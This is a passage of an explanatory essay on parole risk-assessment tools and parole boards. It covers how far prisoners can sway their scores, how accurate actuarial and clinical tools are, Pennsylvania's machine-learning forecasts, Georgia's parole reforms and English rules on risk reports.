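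Burgess built and tested his table on the same men, so it would have done worse with new ones. Carroll and his colleagues later tested their weak formula in Pennsylvania the same way. Burgess's table also left the applicant some influence, because several of the factors were opinions, such as the psychiatrist's forecast and the man's "social type", whose categories included the hobo and the farm boy. An applicant who made a good impression on the prison psychiatrist could earn a point for it.

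### How the Salient Factor Score lost its softer items

The US Parole Commission's Salient Factor Score is the best-known successor to Burgess's table. According to *A Comparison of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines Criminal History Category* (Maxfield, Harer and colleagues, 2005), the federal board piloted the score in 1972, tested it on two more samples of released prisoners, and adopted it in October 1973 as its main decision-making tool.

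The board wanted to forecast reoffending and to treat similar prisoners alike. The Code of Federal Regulations gives "a more consistent exercise of discretion" as one purpose of the parole guidelines. The claim that offenders can't manipulate the score's items appears later. Connecticut, whose parole board began using its own version in 1998, lists this among the score's benefits and cites a 1994 paper by Peter Hoffman, one of the score's developers.

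The original score was easier to manipulate. Its nine items included whether the prisoner had a verified work history, whether he had been dependent on drugs, and whether he planned to live with his wife or children. A prisoner could state such a plan without meaning it. The commission had removed the release-plan item by 1977, and it removed the drug item in the 1998 revision. Maxfield and colleagues report that, over the score's history, the commission dropped items that added no predictive power of their own. The score became harder to manipulate largely because the items an applicant could influence did not improve its predictions.

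Criminal record helped a great deal in predicting how prisoners would do after release. In the sample used to build the score, 88.5% of prisoners with no earlier convictions did well, compared with 60.1% of those with three or more.

### Tools for violence, sexual offences and treatment

Later tools covered other kinds of crime, and some had other purposes. *Risk Assessment Instruments Validated and Implemented in Correctional Settings* (Desmarais and Singh, 2013) places the Salient Factor Score in a second generation of instruments, the first being unaided professional judgement. Canadian researchers built another second-generation tool, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), in 1993 from the records of 618 men who had been assessed or treated at a secure hospital in Ontario. They chose items purely because they predicted violence, so even having killed his victim lowers a man's score,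 as does a diagnosis of schizophrenia.

The Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R) is also meant to identify what kind of help would make an offender less likely to reoffend. Treatment can't be planned around a man's age at his first conviction, so the LSI-R includes his friends, his drinking and his attitudes. The HCR-20 includes a patient's present condition and future circumstances for a similar reason, since clinicians use it to plan how to prevent violence as well as to forecast it.

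| Tool | What the assessor scores | Main sources | How the items become a risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salient Factor Score (general reoffending) | Six items on criminal record and age | Official records | Total from 0 to 10, higher being safer, in four bands |
| VRAG (violence) | 12 items on childhood, alcohol, criminal record, diagnosis and psychopathy, among others | A detailed file | Weighted total puts the person in one of nine groups with known reoffending rates |
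| Static-99 (sexual offences) | Ten items on earlier crimes, victims, age and whether he has lived with a partner | Mostly official records | Total from 0 to 12, in four bands |
| LSI-R (general reoffending) | 54 items in ten areas, from criminal history to attitudes | Interview and records | One point for each problem, with the total in bands |
| HCR-20 (violence) | Ten historical factors, five clinical and five concerning future management | Interview, files and staff | Clinician's overall judgement of low, moderate or high |

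An applicant's charm has little effect on scores from the first three tools in the table, except through one item on the VRAG. That item is psychopathy, as measured by the PCL-R, and it carries more weight than any other, so a man who charmed the psychologist into a low PCL-R score would also get a lower VRAG score. The VRAG's developers scored psychopathy from files, which reduces the problem, but in practice assessors often interview the person.

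### One man, two interviews

Martin is an invented federal prisoner who robbed a bank when he was 29. He had two earlier convictions. For the first, a burglary, he spent nine months in jail and was released five years before the robbery. For the second, a theft, he received probation, which he was still serving when he robbed the bank. The scoring manual is part of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), and the current sheet has six items.

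| Item | Martin's record | Points |
|---|---|---|
| A. Earlier convictions | Two | 1 out of 3 |
| B. Earlier periods in custody of more than 30 days | One | 1 out of 2 |
| C. Age at the current offence, combined with earlier periods in custody | 29, with one period | 3 out of 3 |
| D. At least three years between last release and the current offence | Yes | 1 out of 1 |
| E. Free of probation, parole or custody at the time of the offence | No | 0 out of 1 |
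| F. Aged 41 or over at the time of the offence | No | 0 out of 1 |
| Total | | 6 |

Six points put Martin in the "good" band, the second best of four. The guidelines combine the band with the seriousness of the crime. For an ordinary robbery, they suggest that a man in this band serve 36 to 48 months.

Suppose Martin tells the interviewer that a friend talked him into the robbery and that the bank could afford the loss. Now suppose he instead weeps, names the cashier he threatened, and explains how he will stay away from drink. He scores 6 in both cases. An assessor can complete the score sheet without meeting him, according to the Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *Salient Factor Score 98 (SFS98)*. The second account might still get him released sooner, because the commission can depart from the guidelines if it explains why.

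Martin can change his score by showing that the file is wrong. If another man with the same name committed the burglary, Martin has one earlier conviction and has never been in custody. He then scores 8, which moves him into the "very good" band. The suggested time falls to between 24 and 36 months, so an uncorrected clerical error could keep him in prison for an extra year.

A fixed score also can't reflect crimes that the authorities don't know about, such as the ones John Worboys hid. Some tools leave out even recorded crimes. The State of Oregon acknowledges that its Public Safety Checklist, an actuarial tool, excludes juvenile, federal and out-of-state arrests and convictions, so a man with a long record in Nevada can get a low score in Oregon without deceiving anyone.

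Martin's two interviews would affect his LSI-R score differently. Four of the tool's 54 items concern his attitudes to crime, conventional life, his sentence and supervision. Suppose he has 21 points from the other 50 items. After the first interview, an assessor might add a point for each of the four attitudes, giving a total of 25, which falls in the moderate band in a common version of the scoring. After the second, the assessor might add none, leaving him at 21, in the band below. What he says about his friends and his drinking could lower the total further, unless the assessor checks it with someone else.

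It is harder to say how much Martin would gain on the HCR-20. An assessor rates each item from 0 (absent) to 2 (definitely present), drawing on a semi-structured interview (Gualco, Scarpa and Rensi, 2021, *Assessment of Recidivism Risk in Sex Offenders*). The first clinical item is insight, and Martin's rating for lack of insight could fall from 2 to 0. But the clinician forms the final judgement without a formula, so nobody can calculate how much those two points would change it. One clinician might lower his risk rating from high to moderate because of them, while another might disregard them.

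A score that changes with the interview can be at least as accurate as one that doesn't. If Martin's attitude to crime really has improved, a tool that records the improvement should forecast better than one that ignores it, provided the things assessors rate are linked to reoffending. Denial generally isn't, and *Denial and minimization among sexual offenders* found no link among 436 men assessed after treatment. Nunes and colleagues found that denial went with more sexual reoffending among low-risk men but less among high-risk men. Adding a point for denial would therefore make a tool's forecasts worse for some high-risk men, the group boards worry about most.

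Some ratings also fail to distinguish between people. Gualco and colleagues assessed 44 men imprisoned for sexual offences in central Italy and found significant problems with insight in all of them. An item on which everyone is marked down can't help a board decide whom to release first. The researchers had told the men that taking part would bring them no benefit, so they had little reason to claim insight they didn't have. With parole at stake, more of them would probably have claimed it, and their ratings would have depended partly on how convincingly they did so.

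### What happens when offenders try to look good

Researchers can test how far offenders can shift a risk score by asking them to appear as safe as possible. Gillard and Rogers (2015), in *Denial of risk*, studied how such favourable self-presentation affects risk assessments of psychopathic and non-psychopathic offenders. These experiments test what offenders can do when asked, but a board also needs to know whether real applicants distort their answers enough to make the forecast inaccurate. To find that out, researchers have to follow applicants after release.

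Mills, Loza and Kroner (2003) studied 124 men in Canadian federal prisons, who volunteered while psychologists were assessing them for release decisions. The men answered 72 true-or-false questions about themselves, and the researchers compared the answers with the men's criminal records. The men also completed scales that measure how far a person exaggerates his virtues, for example by claiming never to have told a lie.

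Men who described themselves more favorably had lower risk scores, including on an actuarial tool that someone else completed, and were less likely to reoffend. If dangerous men had been using the questionnaire to conceal their risk, those who claimed the most virtue should have reoffended more than their answers suggested. The scales that measured flattering self-description even improved the prediction of violent reoffending. Mills and colleagues suggest that such men have a lasting tendency to present themselves well, whatever the occasion. A man who cares what other people think of him may also have more reason to stay out of trouble.

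This is good evidence against discarding everything offenders say about themselves, but weaker evidence that a board can trust what they say. The men had volunteered, and those who most wanted to hide something may have declined. An average across 124 men could also hide a few skilled liars. *Do impression management and self-deception distort self-report measures (2018)*, a meta-analysis of studies of offenders, found that the wish to look good does not inevitably ruin self-reports of dynamic risk factors. It advised caution with self-reports of antisocial personality traits, particularly when the person has something to gain.

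Damaging admissions are still the most credible part of what an applicant says, but the LSI-R does not lower the score for candour. If Martin admits that he misses his old friends, he can get a higher risk score than if he had lied.

### How accurate the tools are

Seena Fazel, a psychiatrist at Oxford, and his colleagues (2012) reviewed how well risk tools performed in 73 samples totalling 24,827 people. The median AUC was 0.72 for tools predicting violence, 0.74 for those predicting sexual offending and 0.66 for those predicting any crime. In *Predicting Offenders' Institutional Misconduct and Recidivism*, Hausam, Lehmann and Dahle (2018) classify an AUC of 0.64 as a moderate effect and 0.71 as a large one.

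A tool with a large effect can still produce many false alarms. When Fazel's team counted everyone rated moderate or high risk as flagged, the violence tools flagged 92% of the people who were later violent, but also 64% of those who were not. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 applicants would be violent, the tool would flag 92 of them and 576 of the other 900, so only about 14% of the people flagged would be violent. Of the 332 rated low risk, eight (2.4%) would be violent. A low rating is therefore a good reason to release someone, but a moderate or high rating alone is a poor reason to keep them detained.

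The published accuracy figures may also be too high. Fazel's group found that studies by a tool's designers reported accuracy about twice as high, on one common measure, as independent studies did. Designers may use their own tools more carefully than others do, or studies with disappointing results may go unpublished.

In a review of forecasts about sexual offenders, Hanson and Morton-Bourgon (2009) found that actuarial tools designed to predict sexual reoffending had an average effect equivalent to an AUC of about 0.68, compared with about 0.62 for unstructured professional judgement and 0.63 for structured professional judgement. If a board replaced unstructured judgement with such a tool, it would correctly rank about six more of every 100 pairs made up of one person who reoffends and one who does not. That gain is modest for one applicant but considerable for a board with thousands of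 cases. There were few studies of structured judgement, so its small lead over unstructured judgement is uncertain.

Comparisons between separate studies can mislead, because one study may have followed people whose behaviour was easier to predict. Viljoen and colleagues (2025) avoided this by combining only studies that tested tools and unstructured judgements against each other. The tools again predicted violent, sexual and general reoffending better than unstructured judgements did.

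These comparisons don't establish that the tools do better because they are unaffected by an applicant's persuasiveness. A formula also gives the same weight to the same fact every time, leaves out irrelevant details such as a prisoner's hobbies, and starts from how often similar people have reoffended, which English board members consistently overestimated. To find out how much of the gap comes from persuasion, researchers could repeat Ruback and Hopper's comparison of forecasts made before and after an interview, and compare both sets of forecasts with a tool's.

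### When the applicant really has changed

The main drawback of a tool built on static factors is that people who reform get no credit for it. Martin may spend his years in prison getting sober, learning a trade and paying money to the cashier he threatened, and he will still score 6. Growing older won't change his score either, because the Salient Factor Score uses his age when he committed the robbery. The Static-99 uses age at release, so a man's score can fall as he gets older, and he can't fake his age.

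Oregon compares its checklist to the tables that insurers use and acknowledges that it ignores factors that can change, such as a person's willingness to change. That matters less in insurance, where a mistaken premium only costs the customer money. If a parole board used such a score alone, some prisoners could do nothing to affect when they got out. Even if that made the board's forecasts more accurate on average, it would give prisoners less reason to change.

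It is less clear how much accuracy a board loses by ignoring change. Morgan, Kroner and Mills (2011), in *Re-Entry*, found that adding dynamic factors to static ones did not improve predictions, and that changes in offenders' functioning were unrelated to how they did in the community. Other tools made up of dynamic factors have predicted reoffending about as well as static tools, so the factors themselves must have some predictive value.

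The two findings are compatible. A prisoner who says that only fools work for a living may be a bad risk because of a lasting disposition that also shows in his long record. The board then learns much the same from rating his attitude as from counting his convictions. Whether he becomes safer when he stops saying it is a separate question, which fewer studies measure.

Staged change would also make real change look less important than it is. Suppose that 200 prisoners start out with bad attitudes. Fifty truly change, and 20% of them reoffend. Another 50 only learn to sound as if they have changed, and the remaining 100 do neither. Half of the men in each of these two groups reoffend. Assessors would judge 100 men to have improved, of whom 35% reoffend, compared with 50% of the rest. Real change lowers the reoffending rate by 30 percentage points, but the measured difference would be only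 15, and a small sample might show no difference at all. If this happened in Morgan's study, the remedy would be a measure of change that is harder to fake.

Rating protective factors is one attempt to give credit for improvement. The Structured Assessment of Protective Factors (SAPROF) has 17 items that clinicians use alongside a tool such as the HCR-20. An assessor can verify some of them, such as whether the person has work, takes his medication and lives in supervised housing. Ratings of others, such as his life goals and motivation for treatment, depend largely on what he says. Olver and Riemer found that ratings of protective factors improved predictions for men with high psychopathy scores, which suggests that the approach can work even with practised manipulators. Evidence from hospital patients is less relevant to release, because hospital staff provide many of the protections that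 a person might lack outside. *Strength-based assessment for future violence risk*, for example, tested the SAPROF on patients who were still in Japanese forensic units.

### Ratings by prison officers

Prison officers see how a man behaves from day to day, such as when he loses a card game or hears that his visitor isn't coming. Hausam and colleagues had 76 officers in Berlin rate 272 men, most of them convicted of violent or sexual offences. The officers had known the men for about 19 months on average. They rated how often they had seen each of 40 kinds of behaviour, from never to very frequently. These included lying, arrogance, outbursts of anger and an apparent lack of remorse.

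The ratings fell into three groups: *externalising* behaviour (hostility, self-importance and exploiting other people), *internalising* behaviour (withdrawal and feelings of failure) and *adaptive* behaviour (strengths such as empathy and coping with bad news). Externalising behaviour predicted later misconduct in prison and violent offences after release, and it improved on the LSI-R's predictions of both. The officers' observations therefore included useful information that the LSI-R, an established tool that psychologists had completed from the men's files, had missed.

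Adaptive behaviour predicted whether a man got privileges, such as temporary release or a move to minimum security, but it was not among the significant predictors of violence after release. The people who granted the privileges may have been rewarding pleasant conduct that was a poor guide to danger. The follow-up included only 110 men, and the police suspected 14 of them of a new violent offence. With so few cases, the study could have missed a real effect of adaptive behaviour, and its result for externalising behaviour also needs repeating. The records covered only Berlin, so they left out any offences committed elsewhere.

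In a later study of 277 men, *A Person-Centered Approach to Prison Behavior Based on Officers’ Observations*, Hausam, Lehmann and Dahle (2020) looked for types of prisoner in the officers' ratings. They expected to find a manipulative type who was hostile and exploitative but had good social skills. They found five types, including "aggressive-psychopathic" and "inconspicuous", but no manipulative one. Such men may be rare, or the officers may have seen through their charm and rated them as simply aggressive. A more worrying possibility is that the best manipulators were among the inconspicuous. The ratings can't show which explanation is right, because they record only what the officers noticed.

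Officers also disagree with one another. The average agreement between them was 0.45 in the first study, where 1 would be perfect, and 0.64 and 0.68 in later studies. None of these officers had special training in the scale, so boards could probably improve on the lower figure by training officers or by averaging the ratings of several.

Officers do not report everything they see. Hausam and colleagues cite interviews in which officers said they had got used to antisocial behaviour, lacked time to write it down, or wanted to stay on good terms with the prisoner. Some thought nobody used their reports. In a thesis on offenders in custody, Sweller found that officers seldom put anyone in the most serious category, "Of Major Concern", and that their overall ratings did not always match the misconduct on file.

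Disciplinary records avoid some of these problems, but they miss most of what happens on a prison wing. Hausam and colleagues describe a study of 148 mostly violent offenders that found only a small link between aggressive misconduct in prison and reoffending. Once the researchers allowed for the men's existing risk level, the link remained only for those with three or more aggressive incidents. A board should therefore give little weight to a single fight, but repeated fights add information that the criminal record does not contain.

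The Berlin officers rated men for a research project, and their ratings did not affect parole decisions. If boards began to rely on such ratings, prisoners would have a reason to win the officers over, and an officer with a grudge could keep a man in prison. Each Berlin officer rated about three men, so most men's scores probably came from a single officer. A board could require ratings from several officers on different shifts, collect them every few months from the start of the sentence, and let the prisoner respond to the bad ones. He could still put on an act, but he would have to start years before his hearing and keep it up in front of people who see him every day.

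## What changed when boards received risk scores or lost discretion

An accurate risk score improves release decisions only if it leads a board to decide some cases differently. Researchers could look for such changes in two American states. Pennsylvania's board began receiving new forecasts in 2012, and Georgia's board lost most of its discretion over certain crimes in 1998.

### Pennsylvania's machine-learning forecasts

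After parolees killed two police officers in 2008, Pennsylvania's governor ordered a review of the parole system, and researchers later built a new forecasting tool for the parole board. *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2016) describes how the tool worked and what followed.

The tool used a *random forest*, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts prisoners by a series of questions, such as how old a man was at his first arrest, and forecasts an arrest for a violent crime, an arrest for another crime, or no arrest. The trees differ slightly because the computer builds each one partly at random. The board receives the forecast that the most trees made, along with a reliability rating, which is high if more than half the trees agree. The rating measures only agreement among the trees, so a forecast with a high rating can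 still be wrong.

Most of the tool's information came from official records, but it also used the prisoner's LSI-R score, which depends partly on an interview. A prisoner who impressed the interviewer could still improve his forecast a little.

Between July and December 2012, staff could not prepare every forecast in time for the hearing. Which cases lacked one seemed to depend mostly on timing, so Berk could treat the delay almost like a random experiment. People with and without forecasts were similar in age, criminal record and LSI-R score. But 54% of those with a forecast were in prison for a violent crime, compared with 34% of those without, because staff had given violent cases priority.

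Berk focused on 14,283 people appearing before the board for the first time. The board paroled 62% of those it considered without a forecast and 58% of those it considered with one. He thinks the difference is probably too small to matter, and the imbalance in violent offenders between the two groups may explain about half of it. The board paroled violent offenders about 10 percentage points less often than others, so a group with 20 percentage points more of them would have a parole rate about two points lower even if forecasts had no effect.

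The table shows the share of people paroled when the reliability rating was high. Berk's team also calculated forecasts for the cases where the board never saw one.

| Forecast | Current crime not violent, board had no forecast | Current crime not violent, board had forecast | Current crime violent, board had no forecast | Current crime violent, board had forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrest | 70% | 73% | 58% | 60% |
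| Nonviolent arrest | 51% | 52% | 47% | 45% |
| Violent arrest | 54% | 39% | 40% | 41% |

Even without the forecasts, the board favoured people the tool rated as safe. Berk's explanation is that members already had much of the same information and treated the forecast as one more item in a thick file. The one large change was a fall in the parole rate, from 54% to 39%, for people whose current crime was not violent but who were forecast to be arrested for a violent crime. Members were most likely to learn something new from the forecast in these cases, but Berk doesn't say how many there were, so the fall could be partly due to chance.

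Berk nevertheless concludes that the forecasts seem to have changed the mix of people released. He trained a statistical model to predict the decisions that the board made with forecasts, then applied it to 5,153 people whom the board had judged without them. The model predicted that, with forecasts, the board would have refused 17% of the people it paroled and paroled 48% of those it refused. Berk warns against taking these figures literally, but they are weaker evidence than his warning suggests. His models matched the board's real decisions only about 70% of the time, so this model's predictions would have differed from about 30% of decisions even if the forecasts had made no difference. If the board paroled 62% of these people, the predictions differed from its decisions in 29% of cases, which is about what the model's error rate alone would produce.

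The evidence on rearrests is more encouraging. Berk compared 10,381 people released before and after forecasts became available, following each for two years. Allowing for a gradual trend over time, the odds of a nonviolent arrest under supervision were 19% lower with forecasts, and the odds of a violent arrest were 34% lower. By his figures, the share of parolees arrested for anything would have fallen from about 35% to 30%, and for violence from about 3.3% to 2.3%.

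That is a surprisingly large fall for a board that seems to have changed few decisions. To produce it through release decisions alone, the board would have had to replace one parolee in ten with somebody 50 percentage points less likely to be arrested. Berk suggests that members may have used the forecasts better over time, or that the accompanying training led them to look harder at the rest of the file. Supervision or other policies may also have changed at about the same time. In the published version (2017), he says a reviewer pointed to the Justice Reinvestment Initiative, a package of criminal justice reforms, as another possible influence. When he allowed for a curved trend instead of a straight one, the estimates stayed about the same size but became much less certain. The forecasts may well have helped, and nothing suggests that they put the public at risk, but comparing earlier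 and later releases can't separate their effect from that of other changes.

### What Georgia's board knew

In March 1981, Georgia had to release prisoners earlier than its parole board had wanted. Local jails were so crowded that the governor ordered the state prisons to free several hundred beds. Officials listed nonviolent prisoners by the release dates the board had already set and let them out in that order until there was enough room. Some left a few days early and others most of a year early.

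Kuziemko (2013), in *How Should Inmates Be Released from Prison*, used this episode to test the board's judgement on 519 of these prisoners. Among men who had served the same time, each extra month the board had wanted them to serve was associated with about a 3.6 percentage point higher chance of returning to prison within three years. If two men both left after 12 months, but the board had planned to release one at 13 months and the other at 18, the second would be about 18 percentage points more likely to return.

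The board's planned release date still predicted who would return to prison after Kuziemko controlled for the length of the original sentence, so the sentencing judges' decisions explained little of the link. When she then controlled for offence, age, earlier imprisonment, employment and other factors, the link shrank by less than a quarter, though the evidence for it became weaker. The board apparently knew something about these men that was not in the basic facts of their records.

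Board members can be good at weighing a file even if an interview adds little to it, which may explain why Georgia's board did well when interviewers' forecasts in Pennsylvania in the 1970s were close to worthless. Applicants in Georgia today can't attend a hearing. If that was also true in 1981, the board's useful information came from files and staff reports. Kuziemko could not test whether discipline and prison courses explained the board's success, because the state did not yet keep data on them.

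The Georgia prisoners were also nonviolent and young, averaging 27 years old. Kuziemko could compare different planned release dates, whereas nearly everyone in Pennsylvania got a favourable rating.

*An algorithmic assessment of parole decisions* is much more critical of New York's board. It used machine learning to predict arrests within three years among people paroled between 2012 and 2015, and estimated that the board could have released more than twice as many people without raising the arrest rate. This doesn't contradict Kuziemko, because a board may give riskier people later dates on average and still hold many who are safe to release. New York's board may also lawfully refuse someone because his crime was serious, so some of what looks like bad forecasting may have been a decision about punishment.

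### What prisoners did when parole disappeared

Georgia required people convicted after 1997 of certain crimes, mostly assault and robbery, to serve at least 90% of their sentences. Most people convicted of these crimes had already been serving nearly that much, so the reform mainly took away the hope of being among the few released much earlier. Before the reform, one in ten of these prisoners served about half of their sentence or less. Afterwards, at least nine in ten served more than 80%.

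After the change, these prisoners' rate of return to prison within three years rose by 5 to 7 percentage points relative to that of people convicted of other crimes, depending on what Kuziemko controlled for. This is a substantial rise, since the average return rate in the sample was 22%. The reform also lengthened time served by about two months, which should have lowered the return rate, because she found elsewhere in Georgia's data that longer terms reduced it.

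Behaviour in prison seems to have got worse too. Disciplinary offences rose by about 0.1 per prisoner per year, from an average of 0.8, once Kuziemko left out the most disruptive 2%. With everyone included, the rise was not statistically significant. The most disruptive prisoners had little chance of parole under either system, so the reform gave them less reason to change their behaviour. Prisoners also completed fewer courses, but she treats that result cautiously because prisons were changing how they reported completions.

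GCN (2024), a publication for state and local officials, reports a similar result for another law requiring prisoners to serve most of their sentences. People sentenced under the law were 4.8 percentage points, or 23%, more likely to return to prison within three years than people sentenced just before it.

These findings don't prove that prisoners were calculating their chances. They may have behaved worse because they resented the new rule, and those who served nearly their full sentence had less time under supervision to settle into life outside. The comparison group had committed different crimes, so something else that affected only violent offenders after 1997 could also have contributed. But the rise began with the first prisoners sentenced under the reform, which fits the loss of parole better than a slow change in policing or the economy.

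If the prospect of parole does improve conduct, boards have a reason to reward good behaviour even when they can't tell whether it is sincere. A prisoner who takes a course only to impress the board may still learn something from it. The same reasoning doesn't justify rewarding eloquence at a hearing, because that only gives prisoners a reason to rehearse.

### When boards depart from the score

An *override* is a decision that departs from what a risk tool or guideline indicates. From the 1990s, Georgia's board had a grid that recommended a term based on a prisoner's risk points and the seriousness of his crime. For the less serious crimes that Kuziemko examined, the board followed the grid exactly in 38% of cases and came within four months of it in 64%. For more serious crimes, the figures were 18% and 26%. Pennsylvania's board paroled about 40% of first-time applicants who were forecast,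 with high reliability, to be arrested for a violent crime.

On average, overrides seem to make forecasts worse. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon's 2009 review of forecasts about sexual offenders looked at the few studies in which assessors could adjust an actuarial score. The adjusted ratings predicted reoffending less well than the original scores. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) found much the same in Ontario, where staff could override a score from a tool related to the LSI-R. Staff mostly used overrides to raise ratings, especially for sexual offenders. Some overrides must be right, though. The stroke that left William Smith in a wheelchair made another robbery much less likely, and few scores would have reflected it.

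One likely reason is that assessors raise the rating after a shocking crime, even when the crime does little to predict another offence or the score has already counted it. A likeable applicant could lead them to lower it. The studies mostly concern ratings rather than release decisions. That makes the assessors' judgments easier to check, because people with raised ratings were still released and researchers could see whether they reoffended.

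When boards override a high risk score to release someone, they could learn more about these decisions by recording the reason for each one. If people released because of serious illness did well, and those released because they impressed the panel did badly, a board would know which reasons to trust. It would need many cases for each reason, so several boards might have to pool their records.

### A structured framework for the discussion

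The Canadian psychologist Ralph Serin and his colleagues developed a framework that leaves boards their discretion but makes them use it in a set order. Members start with an actuarial estimate of risk, then decide whether each of seven domains counts for release, counts against it or makes no difference. No formula combines the answers, so the framework is a form of structured professional judgement. California's board introduced a version in 2019.

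Martin, the invented bank robber who gave one interviewer excuses and another a tearful apology, shows where an applicant's account could still matter.

| Domain | What members consider | What Martin can influence by talking |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal and parole history | His pattern of offending and how he did under earlier supervision | Very little, unless the file is wrong |
| Self-control | Whether he acts on impulse, in the past and now | Something, though his record limits it |
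| Programmes | Whether he took courses that suited his problems, and what he gained | His attendance is on file, but he can exaggerate the benefit |
| Behaviour in prison and outside | Discipline, work and any temporary release | Little |
| Change | Whether his attitudes and conduct differ from when he offended | A great deal, if members rely on his word |
| Release plan | Housing, work, support and supervision | The plan is his, but members can check it |
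| Case-specific factors | Anything unusual, such as a serious illness | It depends on the factor |

The order could help because members who start from a figure for similar prisoners are less likely to overestimate how common reoffending is. The list also makes it harder for one striking answer to dominate the decision. But one good impression could still earn a charming applicant credit under self-control, programmes and change. Members would guard against this better if they had to name something he did, such as refusing a drink on temporary release, before marking the change domain in his favour.

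Serin's team has tested the framework mainly by applying it to the files of people in Canada and several American states whose outcomes were already known, and has reported encouraging results. Those results call for some caution because tools perform much better in their designers' own studies than in independent ones. Researchers who code files also never meet the applicants, so these tests can't show whether the framework protects a panel from a persuasive applicant. A stronger test would have some panels use the framework while others carry on as before, then compare how many people each group released and how many of them reoffended.

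The National Institute of Corrections, a US federal agency, describes a structured approach of this kind in a white paper on risk tools. The paper makes the common point that tools draw on data about groups while boards decide about individuals. That is a good reason to look beyond the score, but it doesn't make a judgement about an individual more accurate. A board member who thinks Martin is safer than similar men needs evidence that he differs from them in a way linked to reoffending.

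### When the applicant persuades the report writer

When a board relies less on its own impression of an applicant, it usually relies more on someone else's. In England and Wales, psychologists often have to submit their reports before other staff, who can read them before writing their own. If an applicant misleads the psychologist, the panel may receive several reports that seem to corroborate each other but repeat the same mistake.

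McMurran, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Does Risk Formulation Help Independent Review Board Decisions on Release of Prisoners*, interviewed 19 members of the English board, eight of them psychologists or psychiatrists, about *risk formulations*. These are the parts of psychologists' reports that explain how someone came to offend, what could lead him to reoffend and how to prevent it. A list of risk factors might mention homelessness and drugs, whereas a formulation might explain that a man becomes dangerous only when he is homeless, using a certain drug and back with his old friends, which gives a probation officer something to watch for. Members acknowledged that panels give considerable weight to psychologists' evidence.

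Some psychologists write the formulation together with the prisoner. Members thought this could help him understand his own behaviour, but they worried about relying on what he said. One described formulations based on accounts of the crime very different from those of the judge and witnesses. Another said that a sympathetic explanation can make a man seem less dangerous, because the reader understands why he behaves as he does. A third complained that reports could dwell on how engaging and compliant a prisoner was when the question was "does he still want to rape a child?"

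When an applicant denies the offence, the psychologist has to explain a crime that the man says he didn't commit. Psychologists sometimes substitute another of his offences or attribute the denial to shame, though an innocent man would have no such shame. One board member wanted to know whether the psychologist had evidence of shame in that particular man or was repeating a general claim about denial.

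Members said that a well-told narrative gave them more confidence in the psychologist. They may be right, since a careless assessor is less likely to connect the facts well. But people can build a convincing story out of almost anything, as Dana and colleagues showed with random interview answers. A psychologist who does this may write a more persuasive report than one who admits that parts of the case remain unexplained. McMurran and colleagues recommend that reports separate what the prisoner said from what the records show, and members wanted psychologists to state the limits of their explanations. Both changes would let a panel see how much of a report depends on the applicant's word. The interviews can't show how often formulations mislead panels, because they recorded members' opinions, not decisions.

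Report writers can also introduce errors unrelated to what the applicant says. *Racial Disparities in Lifer Parole Outcomes* (2021) examined more than 700 California hearings and found that Black applicants were less likely than white applicants to get parole. Differences in rehabilitation efforts did not explain the gap. The commissioners' reliance on psychological assessments, judgements of behaviour and prosecutors' recommendations accounted for a significant part of it.

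A board can parole white applicants at a higher rate than Black applicants even if it treats every risk report the same way. Suppose psychologists rate 40% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants as low risk, and the board paroles 50% of those with a low rating and 10% of the rest. It will parole 26% of white applicants and 22% of Black applicants. To find out whether the ratings were unfair, researchers would have to check whether Black and white people with the same rating reoffended at the same rate after release.

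One of the English members raised the opposite concern, that psychologists avoid mentioning race. She described Black prisoners whose formulations contained no hint that racism had shaped their lives. If a psychologist leaves this out, a panel may mistake a man's distrust of officials for hostility or poor insight.

### England's ban on recommendations

In July 2022 the British government tried to reduce the influence of report writers by changing the Parole Board's rules to bar prison and probation staff, including psychologists, from recommending in their reports whether a prisoner should be released. They could still assess the prisoner's risk, and in selected cases the Secretary of State for Justice could give the panel a single official view. The ban removed the assessor's recommendation from the file but left in everything the prisoner had told the assessor. It would also have stopped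 the prison and probation staff who opposed John Worboys's release from telling his panel that they did.

Two prisoners challenged the ban, and in *R (Bailey) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2023) the High Court held it unlawful. The panel acts as a court and the minister is a party to the case, so the ban had let one party keep relevant professional opinion from the panel. Staff then resumed making recommendations.

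Researchers could estimate how much panels depend on recommendations by comparing decisions made during the ban with those made at other times. If panels mostly follow recommendations, staff opinions of a prisoner should have predicted decisions less well during the ban. The comparison would be imperfect because some files still contained older recommendations and psychologists can make their views obvious without stating them.

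The Victims and Prisoners Act 2024 allows a panel to release a prisoner only if there is no more than a minimal risk that he will commit another offence causing serious harm. The Act doesn't define "minimal" as a percentage, and a risk tool can't set that threshold. In a group where 10% of people would be violent, about 2.4% of those rated low risk would be, given the accuracy Fazel's team found for violence tools. A panel would still have to decide whether 2.4% is a minimal risk.

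Under the same Act, the minister can send some release decisions to the High Court, where a second decision-maker may notice that a panel believed a liar. An honest applicant whom the panel disbelieved can only ask the board to reconsider, which may not help him, because a panel can be wrong about a man without being irrational or unfair.
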